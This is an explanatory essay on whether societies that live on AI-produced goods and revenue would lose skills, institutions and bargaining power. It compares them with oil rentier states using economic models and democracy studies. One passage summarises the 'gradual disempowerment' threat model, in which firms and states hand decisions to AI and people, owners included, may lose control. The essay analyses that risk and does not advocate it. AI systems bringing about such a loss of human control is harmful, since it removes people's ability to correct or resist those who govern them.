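# Human dependence on AI provision and what oil states, aid and taxation show about lost capacity

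## AI provision and the argument that it weakens people

Most adults support themselves by working, and most governments fund themselves by taxing wages and what people buy with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) provision is the supply of goods, services and public revenue mainly by AI systems instead of by the labour of the people who receive it. A country would live on AI provision if AI systems produced most of what it consumed and taxes on their owners supplied most of its revenue. No country lives this way yet. Since 2025, several writers have argued that people in such a country would grow weak, however comfortable they were, because nobody powerful would need anything from them. Much of their case rests on a comparison with countries that live on oil.

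### Rents, capacities and two tests

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep an asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to pump and sells for $70, the other $50 is rent, because the owner would keep pumping for far less. A company that charges $10,000 a year for an AI system that does a clerk's job, and spends $4,000 a year running it, earns rent in the same sense. Saudi Arabia is the usual example of a rentier state, which gets its revenue largely from rents, usually paid by foreign buyers, and little from taxing its own people's work.

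Capacity means what a society can still do for itself, and it comes in three kinds. Skills are what people know how to do, from growing wheat to setting a broken leg. Institutions are the organisations and rules through which people act together, such as courts, tax offices, trade unions and an election commission whose count the losers accept. Bargaining power is what people can obtain because they can withhold something that a ruler or a firm needs. These three can change separately. For example, a translator loses bargaining power within a week of clients switching to a machine, even though the skill lasts for years.

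A society that lives on AI provision may have to recover when the supply fails, and may have to resist misrule while the supply continues. In a hypothetical country of five million, AI systems run the farms, the power grid and the clinics, and a tax on the companies that own them pays every adult a monthly income. Nobody goes hungry. One winter the systems stop, because of a software fault or a foreign supplier cutting off the service. Recovery then depends on whether enough people can still run the grid and the dairies without AI, and whether some office can organise them before stocks run out.

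Now suppose the systems never fail, but the president cancels the next election. Knowing how to farm would be little help. People would have to be able to withhold something the president needs, and a president with automated revenue and automated police may need nothing from them. A country that had kept up its farming could recover from the outage and still be helpless against the president. If it instead had a few hundred technicians able and willing to switch off the data centres, it might stop the president but starve in the outage. The population first described has neither the farmers nor the technicians, so it would be helpless in both cases, and income and health statistics would not show this while the supply lasted.

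### How far AI provision has gone

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory, though people still direct most of the research. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes about 90% of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from nothing in February, according to Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). To "lead" a task here means to complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. About 90% of the work involved Claude more loosely, as a collaborator doing large chunks under close human direction.

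Few people outside Anthropic can see how this work gets done, which is the reason the company gives in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for publishing such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that when the evaluation group assessed how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers. For a society that might one day depend on such systems, this is a gap in skills, because the supplier holds the knowledge of how the supply works.

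An AI laboratory is an easy case, though, because its product is software and its staff know the tools better than anybody. In the wider economy, people still earn about half of all income. US employee pay, including benefits, was 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned from production, including profits) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Profits grew faster than pay, which did not necessarily shrink.

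Nobody has shown that AI caused this, and the timing counts against AI as the main cause. In a separate series, labour's share of income in nonfarm business peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, as Phillips shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). At least nine points of the fall therefore came before businesses could use AI chatbots. The share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Sunil's *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions among the causes, along with automation.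 AI may have contributed to the last few points of the fall, but these figures can't show whether it did.

### The argument in six steps

Step by step, the argument that AI provision weakens people runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to produce most output, and so most public revenue.
2. Rulers and firms invest in people, and make concessions to them, largely because they need people's work, taxes and obedience.
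3. Where income does not need the people, that motive lapses.
4. Skills, institutions and bargaining power then decay.
5. All three are slow to rebuild.
6. So the society can neither recover from a failure of the supply nor resist misrule while the supply continues.

Step 1 is a forecast, and anyone who expects human labour to keep most of its value can reject the argument at that point. Step 2 is a claim about how power has worked so far, and nearly all of its force depends on the word "largely". Rulers also build schools because they believe in them, because voters punish those who don't, or because a rival state has built some. If those reasons would be enough by themselves, removing the need for workers changes little. Step 2 also groups together needs that AI might remove at different times. Rulers could stop needing ordinary taxpayers well before they stop needing army recruits, and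 in the meantime they would still have to keep the recruits content, and probably their families too.

The three claims in step 4 are not equally secure. People lose bargaining power almost by definition once they are no longer needed, but skills and institutions can last longer. People kept sailing and baking bread after engines and factories made both unnecessary, and a school can outlive the reason a ministry founded it. Someone could therefore accept everything up to step 3 and still expect a rich, idle population to keep many abilities out of interest or caution. But those might not be the right abilities, or enough people might not keep them to meet a country's needs.

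Step 5 needs a time limit. In the outage, rebuilding is too slow if it takes longer than the food stores, spare parts and foreign help last. Against a president who cancels elections, it is too slow if the president can consolidate power before people reorganise. The conclusion therefore contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The claim about recovery requires skills and institutions to have decayed, while the claim about misrule mainly requires people to have lost bargaining power, which could happen even in a country full of competent farmers and electricians.

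### Two versions of the argument

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) name their version of the argument after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their people badly. They begin from step 2, arguing that powerful actors such as states, companies and bureaucracies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A government that taxes engineers has reason to build universities and honest courts. A software firm short of programmers offers them stock options and free meals. Once AI brings in the money, this spending no longer pays for itself.

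On this account AI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few firms and states control it, and the income does not depend on the population at large. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when rich countries get as large a share of their revenue from AI companies as Norway and Saudi Arabia get from oil, which is about 30% and 75% respectively. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The gauge is rough at best, since by Drago and Laine's own account Norway has used its oil to benefit nearly everybody. The share of revenue shows that a government could neglect its people and still fund itself, but not that it will.

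Drago and Laine support step 1 by describing how a company would shed its staff. A laptop only helps an analyst work faster, whereas an AI system could do a junior employee's work alone for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They expect that most firms would first stop hiring at the bottom, without dismissing anyone, then let AI take over the layers above one at a time, and that firms that held back would lose to competitors that did not. They grant that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, and they call the final stage, a company with no human employees, the most speculative.

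People lose leverage along the way, including talented people. At present, talent is hard to buy because it is scarce, investors often can't recognise it, and the best mathematician or artist may not be for sale. But anyone who can pay for the computing can run as many copies as they like of an AI system that matches the mathematician. So capital buys results more easily than ever, and people who start without money can no longer rise through ability. The best outcome Drago and Laine see on this path is a much richer and more static Norway, in which everyone lives well and nobody without capital affects much beyond their own circle.

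One objection to the argument that AI provision weakens people is that abundance would make this harmless. The argument's proponents answer that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect the arrangement to break down. It shows only that most people could do nothing about it if it did.

Drago and Laine support step 2 with the shift from bronze to iron as well as with oil, citing *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Ironworking let states arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread, and economic inequality fell. This fits step 2 well, because the people whom rulers needed in battle gained. But the change was slow,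 and a few cases cannot show how often rulers went on treating a group decently after they stopped needing it. Drago and Laine say that cultures and institutions have much inertia, and claim only that incentives win in the long run.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* why economies, cultures and states satisfy human wants as well as they do. They call this "alignment", a term AI researchers more often use for whether an AI system does what people want. They find that two things maintain it. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, which ties them implicitly to human interests. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit tie may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen these systems without it.

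For the state, they trace the tie through three groups of people. Taxpayers fund the government, so it gains when they prosper. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, and citizens can argue with them. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security service. If AI systems took over most of these roles, elections might still be held, but a government that ignored the result would face much weaker consequences. Including soldiers and officials makes this a stronger version of step 3 than one based on revenue alone, because an oil state still needs both.

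Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason for skills to decay early, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. When students and firms expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop paying for training in it, and the resulting shortage of trained people hastens the switch to AI. If this is common, the expectation alone can start the decay in step 4 before step 1 comes true.

In their account, how badly people fare depends on which of two conditions follows. Under relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps on state payments, but their influence over the economy dwindles. This is roughly the example of the well-fed country with the president. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains people need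 to survive.

The two versions differ on who ends up in charge. In Drago and Laine's version, it is mostly the people who owned capital or ran a state when AI replaced labour, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an outcome in which no human group is in charge. Each firm and ministry hands decisions to AI because its rivals do, nobody plans the result, and the owners may lose control along with everyone else. Their account also covers culture, where AI systems could come to supply news, arguments and companionship, and it describes how losses in one area worsen losses in others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, which weakens the regulation that might have protected workers.

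Drago and Laine also differ from Kulveit and colleagues over redistribution, and this difference matters more for the two tests. Drago and Laine doubt that governments will share the income from AI widely, because public finances are tight and the large reductions in inequality of the past came with total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that hands out the income from AI no longer depends on its taxpayers, while its citizens now depend on it. Generous payments would prove Drago and Laine wrong about poverty but would not remove this dependence.

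Both works are mainly about misrule and cover outages and supply cut-offs less. Apart from anticipatory disinvestment, they offer little support for the claim that a society dependent on AI provision could not recover from losing it.

### The rent effect and the displacement effect

Both versions treat two separate causes as one. The rent effect is the change in a ruler's conduct when the ruler's income does not depend on the people. The displacement effect is the change that follows when people's work loses value because machines do it more cheaply. An oil discovery can bring a large rent effect with hardly any displacement. It fills the treasury, but an oil well cannot teach children or mend a roof, so teachers and roofers can still sell their work. The power loom brought displacement without the rent effect, since it ruined hand weavers but governments needed taxpayers and soldiers as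 much as before. AI provision would bring both effects at once, and across most occupations.

When the price of oil collapses, a government can still try to tax its people, because their work is worth something. After displacement, there would be much less to tax. Displacement could also come without much rent, if AI companies competed so hard that prices fell close to costs. People would then lose their wages, and although goods would be cheap, the state would have neither wages nor large profits to tax.

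This distinction also means that oil states and aid recipients are evidence only about the rent effect. If oil income makes governments less accountable, that supports steps 2 and 3 but doesn't show what happens to people whose trades have lost their value. AI could still harm people through displacement even if oil income is harmless.

Nobody knows how strong displacement will be. Both Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine use a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages rise as machines take over tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. If the real economy behaves like that, good wages today are no evidence against a later crash. In a gentler scenario of the same model, some tasks resist automation, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Drago and Laine also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence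 is about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. He argues that a flood of AI labour would make capital and land scarce by comparison, so their owners would collect the gains, while AI systems could work for less than the cost of a human's food.

### Ways of testing such claims

No country has lived on AI provision, so researchers have to study the closest comparable cases. The simplest method compares countries, such as those with much oil and those with none. It covers many cases, but oil states also differ from others in region, history and other ways, any of which might be the real cause. Comparing a country with itself before and after a discovery or a jump in prices removes the influence of whatever about the country stays the same, which statisticians do with country fixed effects. It doesn't remove the influence of other events in the same years, such as a war. Local windfalls allow a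 closer match, because two districts can share a national government and laws while only one receives oil royalties, though they show more about local government than national government. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot who pays a tax or receives a grant, so only chance separates the groups at the start. This gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but usually with small sums over a year or two, whereas the argument about AI concerns most of a country's income for decades.

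## How income without taxpayers changes a ruler's choices

By the 1980s, economists and political scientists who studied the Middle East had worked out much of steps 2 and 3, with oil in place of AI. They argued that a government with enough oil money need not tax its people, and that people who pay no tax have less power over it. Such a government can still have a reason to build schools, because a ruler with oil can profit from an educated population. Whether the ruler invests in education depends on what else the ruler wants and fears.

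### What makes a state rentier

In the early twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran gave the term its current meaning, which is based on rents from abroad, as Ross explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001).

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions for a rentier state. Rents dominate the economy, and they come from abroad. Only a few people help produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends the money. The government is the main recipient. The Arab oil states met all four. Oil brought in more than 90% of their government revenue, but no more than 2 or 3% of their workers produced or distributed it.

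Beblawi insisted that the rents come from abroad, because rents from inside a country depend on somebody else's production there. Landlords, for example, can live off their tenants only while the tenants grow something, but oil money from abroad can support a whole country that makes little else.

Beblawi argued that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand much less political participation, and that the budget becomes a list of benefits for the state to hand out. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from prominent families at prices largely unrelated to market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Most citizens of the oil states who wanted a government job could get one. Foreign companies could sell only through local agents, who took a share. Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor on *The Rentier State*, distinguished production states,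 which rely on what their people produce, from allocation states, which mainly distribute income from elsewhere.

Beblawi also believed that oil money damaged people's attitude to work, because it broke the link between effort and reward. Young Kuwaiti graduates left their jobs to speculate on the Souk al-Manakh, an unofficial stock market where buyers paid with post-dated cheques until it crashed in 1982. This is weak evidence for his view, since countries that live on wages have stock bubbles too. Employers in the Gulf brought in foreigners to do much of the productive work because too few citizens had the right skills. This looks only a little like displacement, since the citizens' own work had not lost its value.

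### Norway, a canal, a beach resort and a single company

Norway meets every condition except the dominance of rent. Foreigners buy its oil, few Norwegians work in the industry, and the state collects much of the rent. But in 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait, and Ross ranked it sixteenth among oil-reliant states. Most Norwegians work and pay tax, so Norway's good government doesn't refute a theory about states that live mainly on rent. For the same reason, a country that expects to get three-quarters of its revenue from AI can't take reassurance from Norway.

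A small state that lived on canal tolls would be a full rentier state. Foreign shipping companies would pay it for its location, and a few thousand pilots and engineers could keep the income coming. Beblawi called Egypt semi-rentier because about 45% of its GDP came from the Suez Canal, oil, foreign aid, tourists and money sent home by Egyptians working abroad. That figure overstates Egypt's rent, since the migrants and hotel staff earned their money by working.

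A country that depends on beach tourism, like an oil state, earns money from foreigners through a natural resource. But Beblawi does not count it as a rentier state if most people help earn that income, for example as cooks, drivers and cleaners. They could ruin a tourist season by striking, which gives them bargaining power that the citizens of an oil state lack.

Ross counts a state that lives on the corporate tax of one mining company as a rentier state, even though all its revenue is officially tax. His reason is that governments can capture rents through corporate taxes as well as through royalties or state ownership. Similarly, a tax on one AI company with 2,000 staff would leave a government about as independent of its population as an oil royalty would.

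Beblawi's definition of a rentier state requires rents to come from abroad. It would exclude a country whose AI company sold mostly to customers at home, because the company's profits would be internal rent. Beblawi set this condition because internal rent needs a productive population to pay it. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the producing, since internal rent could then support a state without a productive population.

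The government might also fail to get the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company runs the AI systems, charges local firms a licence fee and books the profit abroad. A tax on robots is easy to collect because the robots are in the country, but in the model they earn little rent. Only a levy on AI revenue or on the licence fee reaches the large profits. A country that collected neither levy could lose its wage taxes without becoming a rentier state. Its people would lose jobs to automation, and the rent would go to whichever government could tax the parent company.

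### Low taxes, paid repression and stalled modernisation

Ross describes three ways oil could free a government from having to answer to its people. One combines low taxes with patronage. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand representation, and the government can use jobs and favours to win over those who demand it anyway. It can also keep independent business and civic groups from forming. After oil was discovered in Kuwait and Qatar, for example, their governments became less accountable to the merchants. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s when foreign aid and migrants' earnings fell.

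The political scientist John Waterbury doubts the theory's claim about taxes. He found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. If he is right, people in the region lost less leverage when their taxes fell than the theory implies.

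Oil can also pay for repression. People in an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but the government can afford more police and soldiers to stop them. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a presidential guard. But a large army doesn't prove that a government intends to repress its people, because oil can also set off regional conflicts that lead governments to arm.

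Ross's remaining explanation, stalled modernisation, works through social change and doesn't require a plan by the ruler. Economic growth usually brings more education and more specialised jobs. Educated people organise more easily, and workers with specialised skills are hard to replace, so both groups can press the elite for concessions. Growth from oil can raise incomes without these changes. This is the closest of Ross's explanations to the AI argument, but Gulf workers never gained this leverage, whereas a rich country adopting AI would already have a large, specialised workforce that would lose it through displacement.

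All three explanations could be true together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Gwenn Okruhlik, another political scientist, complained that the idea of the rentier state had come to imply so much that it had lost its content. Over a decade later, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) still found no consensus on the mechanism, though most studies agreed that oil helps autocracies last.

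### Why rents make office worth more

Rents also give a ruler more to lose by leaving office. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013), in *Political foundations of the resource curse*, model a politician who controls a natural resource and faces an election. The politician can keep the income or use it to hire voters into public jobs. They assume that these jobs pay better than private work and produce nothing, but holding one makes a voter more likely to support the politician.

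Suppose a public job costs $20,000 before the election and another $20,000 after it if the politician wins. With an even chance of winning, the expected cost is $30,000. If each job raises the chance of winning by one in a million, hiring pays only when another term would bring in more than $30 billion. A politician who expects $10 billion will hire nobody, while one who expects $50 billion will hire many people.

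A lasting boom therefore expands the public payroll, because it makes the next term more valuable. A brief boom shrinks the payroll, because the politician extracts more of the resource while the price is high, which leaves less to win at the election. In the model, total income rises with a boom where institutions prevent politicians from buying votes with jobs, but may fall where they don't. Robinson and colleagues use this to explain both Botswana and Venezuela. They think the model also applies to dictators, since they need supporters too.

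Robinson and colleagues concede that their original 2006 version of the model did not properly explain why a re-elected politician would keep the new staff instead of firing them. The simpler version just assumes that the politician keeps them. This assumption matters because the jobs would win much less support if voters expected to lose them after the election.

It also assumes that people still have votes or loyalty to sell. The politician pays for these even though the people's work in a public office is worthless. This gives them some bargaining power, and an AI-funded ruler who still needed supporters would also have reason to pay them. People whose support made no difference would get nothing.

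### A ruler who profits from productive people

Patronage doesn't explain why a selfish ruler would build a road, but tax revenue can. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, start from a bandit leader who seizes a territory and holds it. Because he stays, he can take a share of output every year instead of stealing everything at once, and his share is worth more if people produce more. He therefore limits taxes and pays for public goods. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, show how much such a ruler spends on those goods. If he takes 40% of output, he keeps spending until the last dollar raises output by only $2.50, which brings back one dollar in tax.

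A small version of this model shows what rent adds. Let G be spending on schools, roads and courts. People produce A√G, where A measures the value of their work, and the square root means that each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before. The ruler takes a share t of this output and also has rent R, so the ruler's net income is

tA√G + R − G.

One more unit of G brings in tA/(2√G) of extra tax. The ruler stops when this equals 1, which happens at

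G = (tA/2)².

R does not appear in the answer. With t at 0.4, the results are:

| Value of people's work (A) | Rent (R) | Spending (G) | People's output | People keep | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 1,100 |

Rent of 1,000 makes the ruler much richer but does not change spending on schools, roads and courts. A school that raised tax revenue by more than it cost still does so after an oil discovery, and a greedy ruler will still want the profit. The result would be the same if the ruler also chose the tax rate, because the rent does not depend on that rate.

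Displacement is different. If machines halve the value of people's work, the ruler cuts spending from 400 to 100. If spending had stayed at 400, people would have produced 1,000, but after the cut they produce 500. People who lost half their earning power therefore lose three-quarters of their income.

The bottom row, with both rent and displacement, is the closest to AI provision. The ruler has almost three times as much as in the top row, and the people have a quarter as much. The ruler could make up the people's entire loss of 900 and still have 200 left, but a purely selfish ruler has no reason to do so.

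*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the analogy with oil states. It describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Beblawi's account of free and sometimes excellent public services in the Gulf. In the model, a change in the source of revenue gives a ruler no reason to neglect people. *The Intelligence Curse* claims that educating people for jobs would no longer bring a return. That claim is about A, and the model supports it.

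Rent could even increase spending on schools. A ruler who can raise only 250 before the schools pay off will spend 250, but would spend 400 with an advance of oil money. A government that counted its people's whole gain, instead of just the 40% it collects, would want to spend 2,500, which it couldn't afford at this tax rate without the rent.

The model also groups together things that AI would affect differently. Machines need power lines, ports and courts that enforce contracts, so a ruler whose income came from AI might maintain all of these and neglect only the schools. The country would then lose skills faster than institutions, though the surviving institutions might mostly serve the owners of the machines.

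### When rent alone does harm

The result that rent is harmless depends on the ruler always wanting more money and never fearing a loss of power. Suppose instead that the ruler needs 300 for the palace and guards, and doesn't think any more than that is worth the work of governing. Without rent, this ruler must spend 100 on schools, roads and courts to raise 400 in tax, leaving 300. With rent of 300 or more, the ruler can spend nothing on them. In this case rent alone removes the motive to invest, as described in step 3.

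For this ruler, moderate displacement has the opposite effect. If the value of people's work falls from 100 to 90, the ruler has to raise spending from 100 to about 172 to collect the same net income. The ruler invests because of a need for income, and rent removes that need. The argument only requires that extra money matters less to a rich ruler, while good schools remain as much trouble to run as before. It doesn't require a strict limit on how much money a ruler wants, which would be implausible because a ruler can always find another palace or war to pay for.

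Opposition to taxes gives a ruler with rent another reason to neglect schools. Suppose a 40% tax has an even chance of causing an uprising in which the ruler loses everything, while not taxing is safe. A ruler without rent taxes anyway, because an even chance of 400 is better than nothing. A ruler with rent of 1,000 would give up a safe 1,000 for an even chance of 1,400, which is worth 700 on average. So this ruler abolishes the tax and no longer gets any return on schools. This supports the part of step 2 about taxes and concessions, but only where taxpayers resist. If Waterbury is right about the Middle East, rulers there had less to fear from taxing.

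Gulf rulers did build schools and hospitals without taxing, however, so they must have had another reason. A ruler who neglects the people may lose power. Suppose a ruler has a 20% chance of losing power, and spending 100 on free clinics would halve it. The clinics would lower the ruler's expected income from 320 to 270 if rent is 400, but raise it from 1,120 to 1,170 if rent is 1,400. In this case, higher rent leads the ruler to spend more on the people, as long as their discontent is a threat.

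*Leader behaviour and the natural resource curse* reaches a similar conclusion about growth. Some effects of rent lead a ruler to invest more in roads and the rule of law, while others can make that investment drop catastrophically. According to the paper, predicting which effects will prevail requires knowing how resources affect the ruler's chance of keeping power.

Guards can also change that chance. If spending 100 on them cut the risk to 5%, the ruler with 1,400 would expect 1,235 and would prefer guards to clinics. The ruler with only 400 would buy neither. Rent therefore pays for repression that would otherwise be a waste of money. People lose bargaining power but not necessarily skills, since the ruler still profits from educated taxpayers. In the earlier example, guards could even bring schools back by making it safe to tax again. This version supports the conclusion about misrule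 but gives little support to the one about recovery.

But rent attracts rivals. A ruler who expects to lose power soon gains more by seizing property than by waiting to collect taxes on it, as *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) points out. In *Power Struggles and the Natural Resource Curse*, Caselli (2006) argues that resource wealth makes such short horizons more common because it provokes fights over control of the state. In this model, a potential coup leader chooses between seizing the government's revenue and starting a business, and oil increases the revenue there is to seize.

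If schools bring a return only in later years, a ruler with a 50% chance of lasting that long counts only half of it. The best G then falls from 400 to 100, as it did when machines halved the value of people's work. Rent that brings coups can therefore erode skills and institutions even while people's work keeps its full value, which supports step 4 without any displacement. Rent that pays for a reliable guard could raise spending from 100 back to 400. An AI-funded ruler with automated guards might be more secure than any oil monarch, and so more patient, but that patience would do little for schools if people's work no longer brought in any tax.

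## Oil wealth and the survival of autocracies

A ruler with rent might neglect the people, buy their support or pay guards to control them, and we can't tell from theory alone which is most common. Since 2001, political scientists have compared oil states with other countries to find out. They can't measure people's bargaining power directly, so they look at what people usually gain from it, such as free elections and limits on what a ruler may do. They use the term "political resource curse" for the claim that resource income makes governments less accountable, to distinguish it from the claim that such income slows growth. Most published studies support the political claim in some form, but researchers still disagree about when, where and for which governments it holds.

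### Oil exporters on the democracy scale

Ross framed the debate in 2001 by testing, in effect, whether an oil exporter became less democratic over five years than an otherwise similar country without oil. His data covered 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He measured democracy by the Polity index, which scores how a country chooses its rulers and limits their power, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its oil exports five years earlier, controlling for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, OECD membership and worldwide trends.

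Oil lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points out of 10 if the country relied on it as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995. Exports of metals and other minerals lowered the score at least as much, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and brings a government little rent.

The loss was larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, all for export. Five years later, its democracy score is 0.93 points lower if income per head started at $800, but only 0.16 points lower if it started at $8,000. The difference arises mostly because the field makes up about 38% of the poor country's enlarged economy and about 6% of the richer one's. In Ross's equation, a rich country that relied on oil as heavily as the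 poor one would lose just as much.

His decision to hold income equal is also questionable, because it compares Kuwait with other rich countries, most of them democracies, when Kuwait would probably have been poor without oil. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) reports that when the political scientist Michael Herb recalculated income without the resource wealth in 2005, the link between resources and weak accountability disappeared. So whether oil looks harmful depends partly on how rich one thinks countries like Kuwait would have been without it.

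### Two centuries of data and no curse

Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. His result therefore came mostly from differences between countries, and ten of the fifteen countries most reliant on oil were in the Middle East and North Africa.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that some other feature of these countries could explain the entire link between oil and autocracy. Bad government can also raise a country's reliance on oil. If oil brings in $20 billion of a $100 billion economy and a dictator ruins half of the rest, oil's share rises from 20% to 33% with no increase in oil production. A researcher comparing countries at that point might wrongly conclude that oil caused the dictatorship.

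To avoid these problems, Haber and Menaldo collected data back to 1800 and followed countries over time. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), Haber and Menaldo first plotted the records of 53 countries that relied on resources. In eight of them, democracy scores tended to fall as resource income rose, as the resource curse hypothesis predicts. Scores and income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo then ran statistical tests with fixed effects on as many as 163 countries, up to 2006. They again found no curse, and in many versions of the test, countries with more resource income became slightly more democratic.

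### What changed in the 1970s

Using data that Haber and Menaldo shared, Andersen and Ross reached the opposite conclusion about recent decades. They objected to judging oil's effect by the 53 graphs because the graphs covered only countries with resources. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became much more so. A doctor who saw only treated patients could likewise think a harmful drug was safe because most of them recovered, without knowing that untreated patients recovered faster.

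Two centuries of data also contain less information about oil than one would expect. No country produced any between 1800 and 1860, and none produced $100 worth per head, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries had reached that level by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

Andersen and Ross therefore split the record by period and compared how often countries moved from autocracy to democracy. The table gives the chance of such a move in an average year, first with $100 of oil per head as the threshold for an oil producer and then with $500.

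| Years | Below $100 | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.26% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Until 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether autocracies became democracies. After that, autocracies without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and almost five times the rate of large producers. An autocracy with a 3.51% chance each year would have a 54% chance of becoming a democracy at some point in the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, compared with 15% for one with a 0.74% chance each year.

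These raw rates can't separate the effect of oil from that of region or culture, so Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's own model, which includes country fixed effects and controls for income, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region and the world. Their only change was to let oil have a different effect before and after a chosen year. For every cutoff they tried from 1982 to 1990, countries with more oil became significantly less democratic afterwards. With a 1980 cutoff, the effect of oil clearly changed, but its overall effect after that year was not significant. The effects were almost five times as large when they looked at changes over five years instead of one. That makes sense if institutions change slowly, and if governments use savings to keep spending steady when the oil price moves.

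The effect is modest when measured in points on a democracy scale. In another version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil per head lowered a country's score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years if 1984 was the dividing year, and by only 1 point if it was 1980. Even with 1984, which fitted the data best, oil accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries. Andersen and Ross think such figures understate the harm because they average autocracies, which oil protects, with democracies, which it seems not to affect.

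Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking the rent from foreign companies. Until the late 1960s, seven large Western firms, the Seven Sisters, controlled most of the oil industry outside the West and kept most of its rent. During the 1970s, almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the firms' local assets, most often between 1973 and 1976, and others forced better terms on the firms. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If this explanation is right, it strongly supports the idea of a rent effect, because the oil was much the same and only the recipient of the money had changed.

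Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove their explanation without better data on when each government gained control. Oil prices also jumped twice in the 1970s, so there was more rent to take. And dictatorships were falling in many parts of the world in the 1980s and 1990s, so any protection that oil gave rulers would have been easier to see then. An oil-funded ruler in 1955 may have been just as hard to remove, but fewer people were trying. The similar rates before 1980 count against that, but they come from few countries. Only eleven countries produced $100 of oil per head in 1960 and went on doing so, including Canada and the United States.

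### Measuring the government's money

If the effect depends on who gets the money, oil output is the wrong thing to measure. A country can pump a lot of oil while a foreign company keeps the profit or the government raises most of its revenue from ordinary taxpayers. Most studies used output or exports anyway, because records of government revenue were poor.

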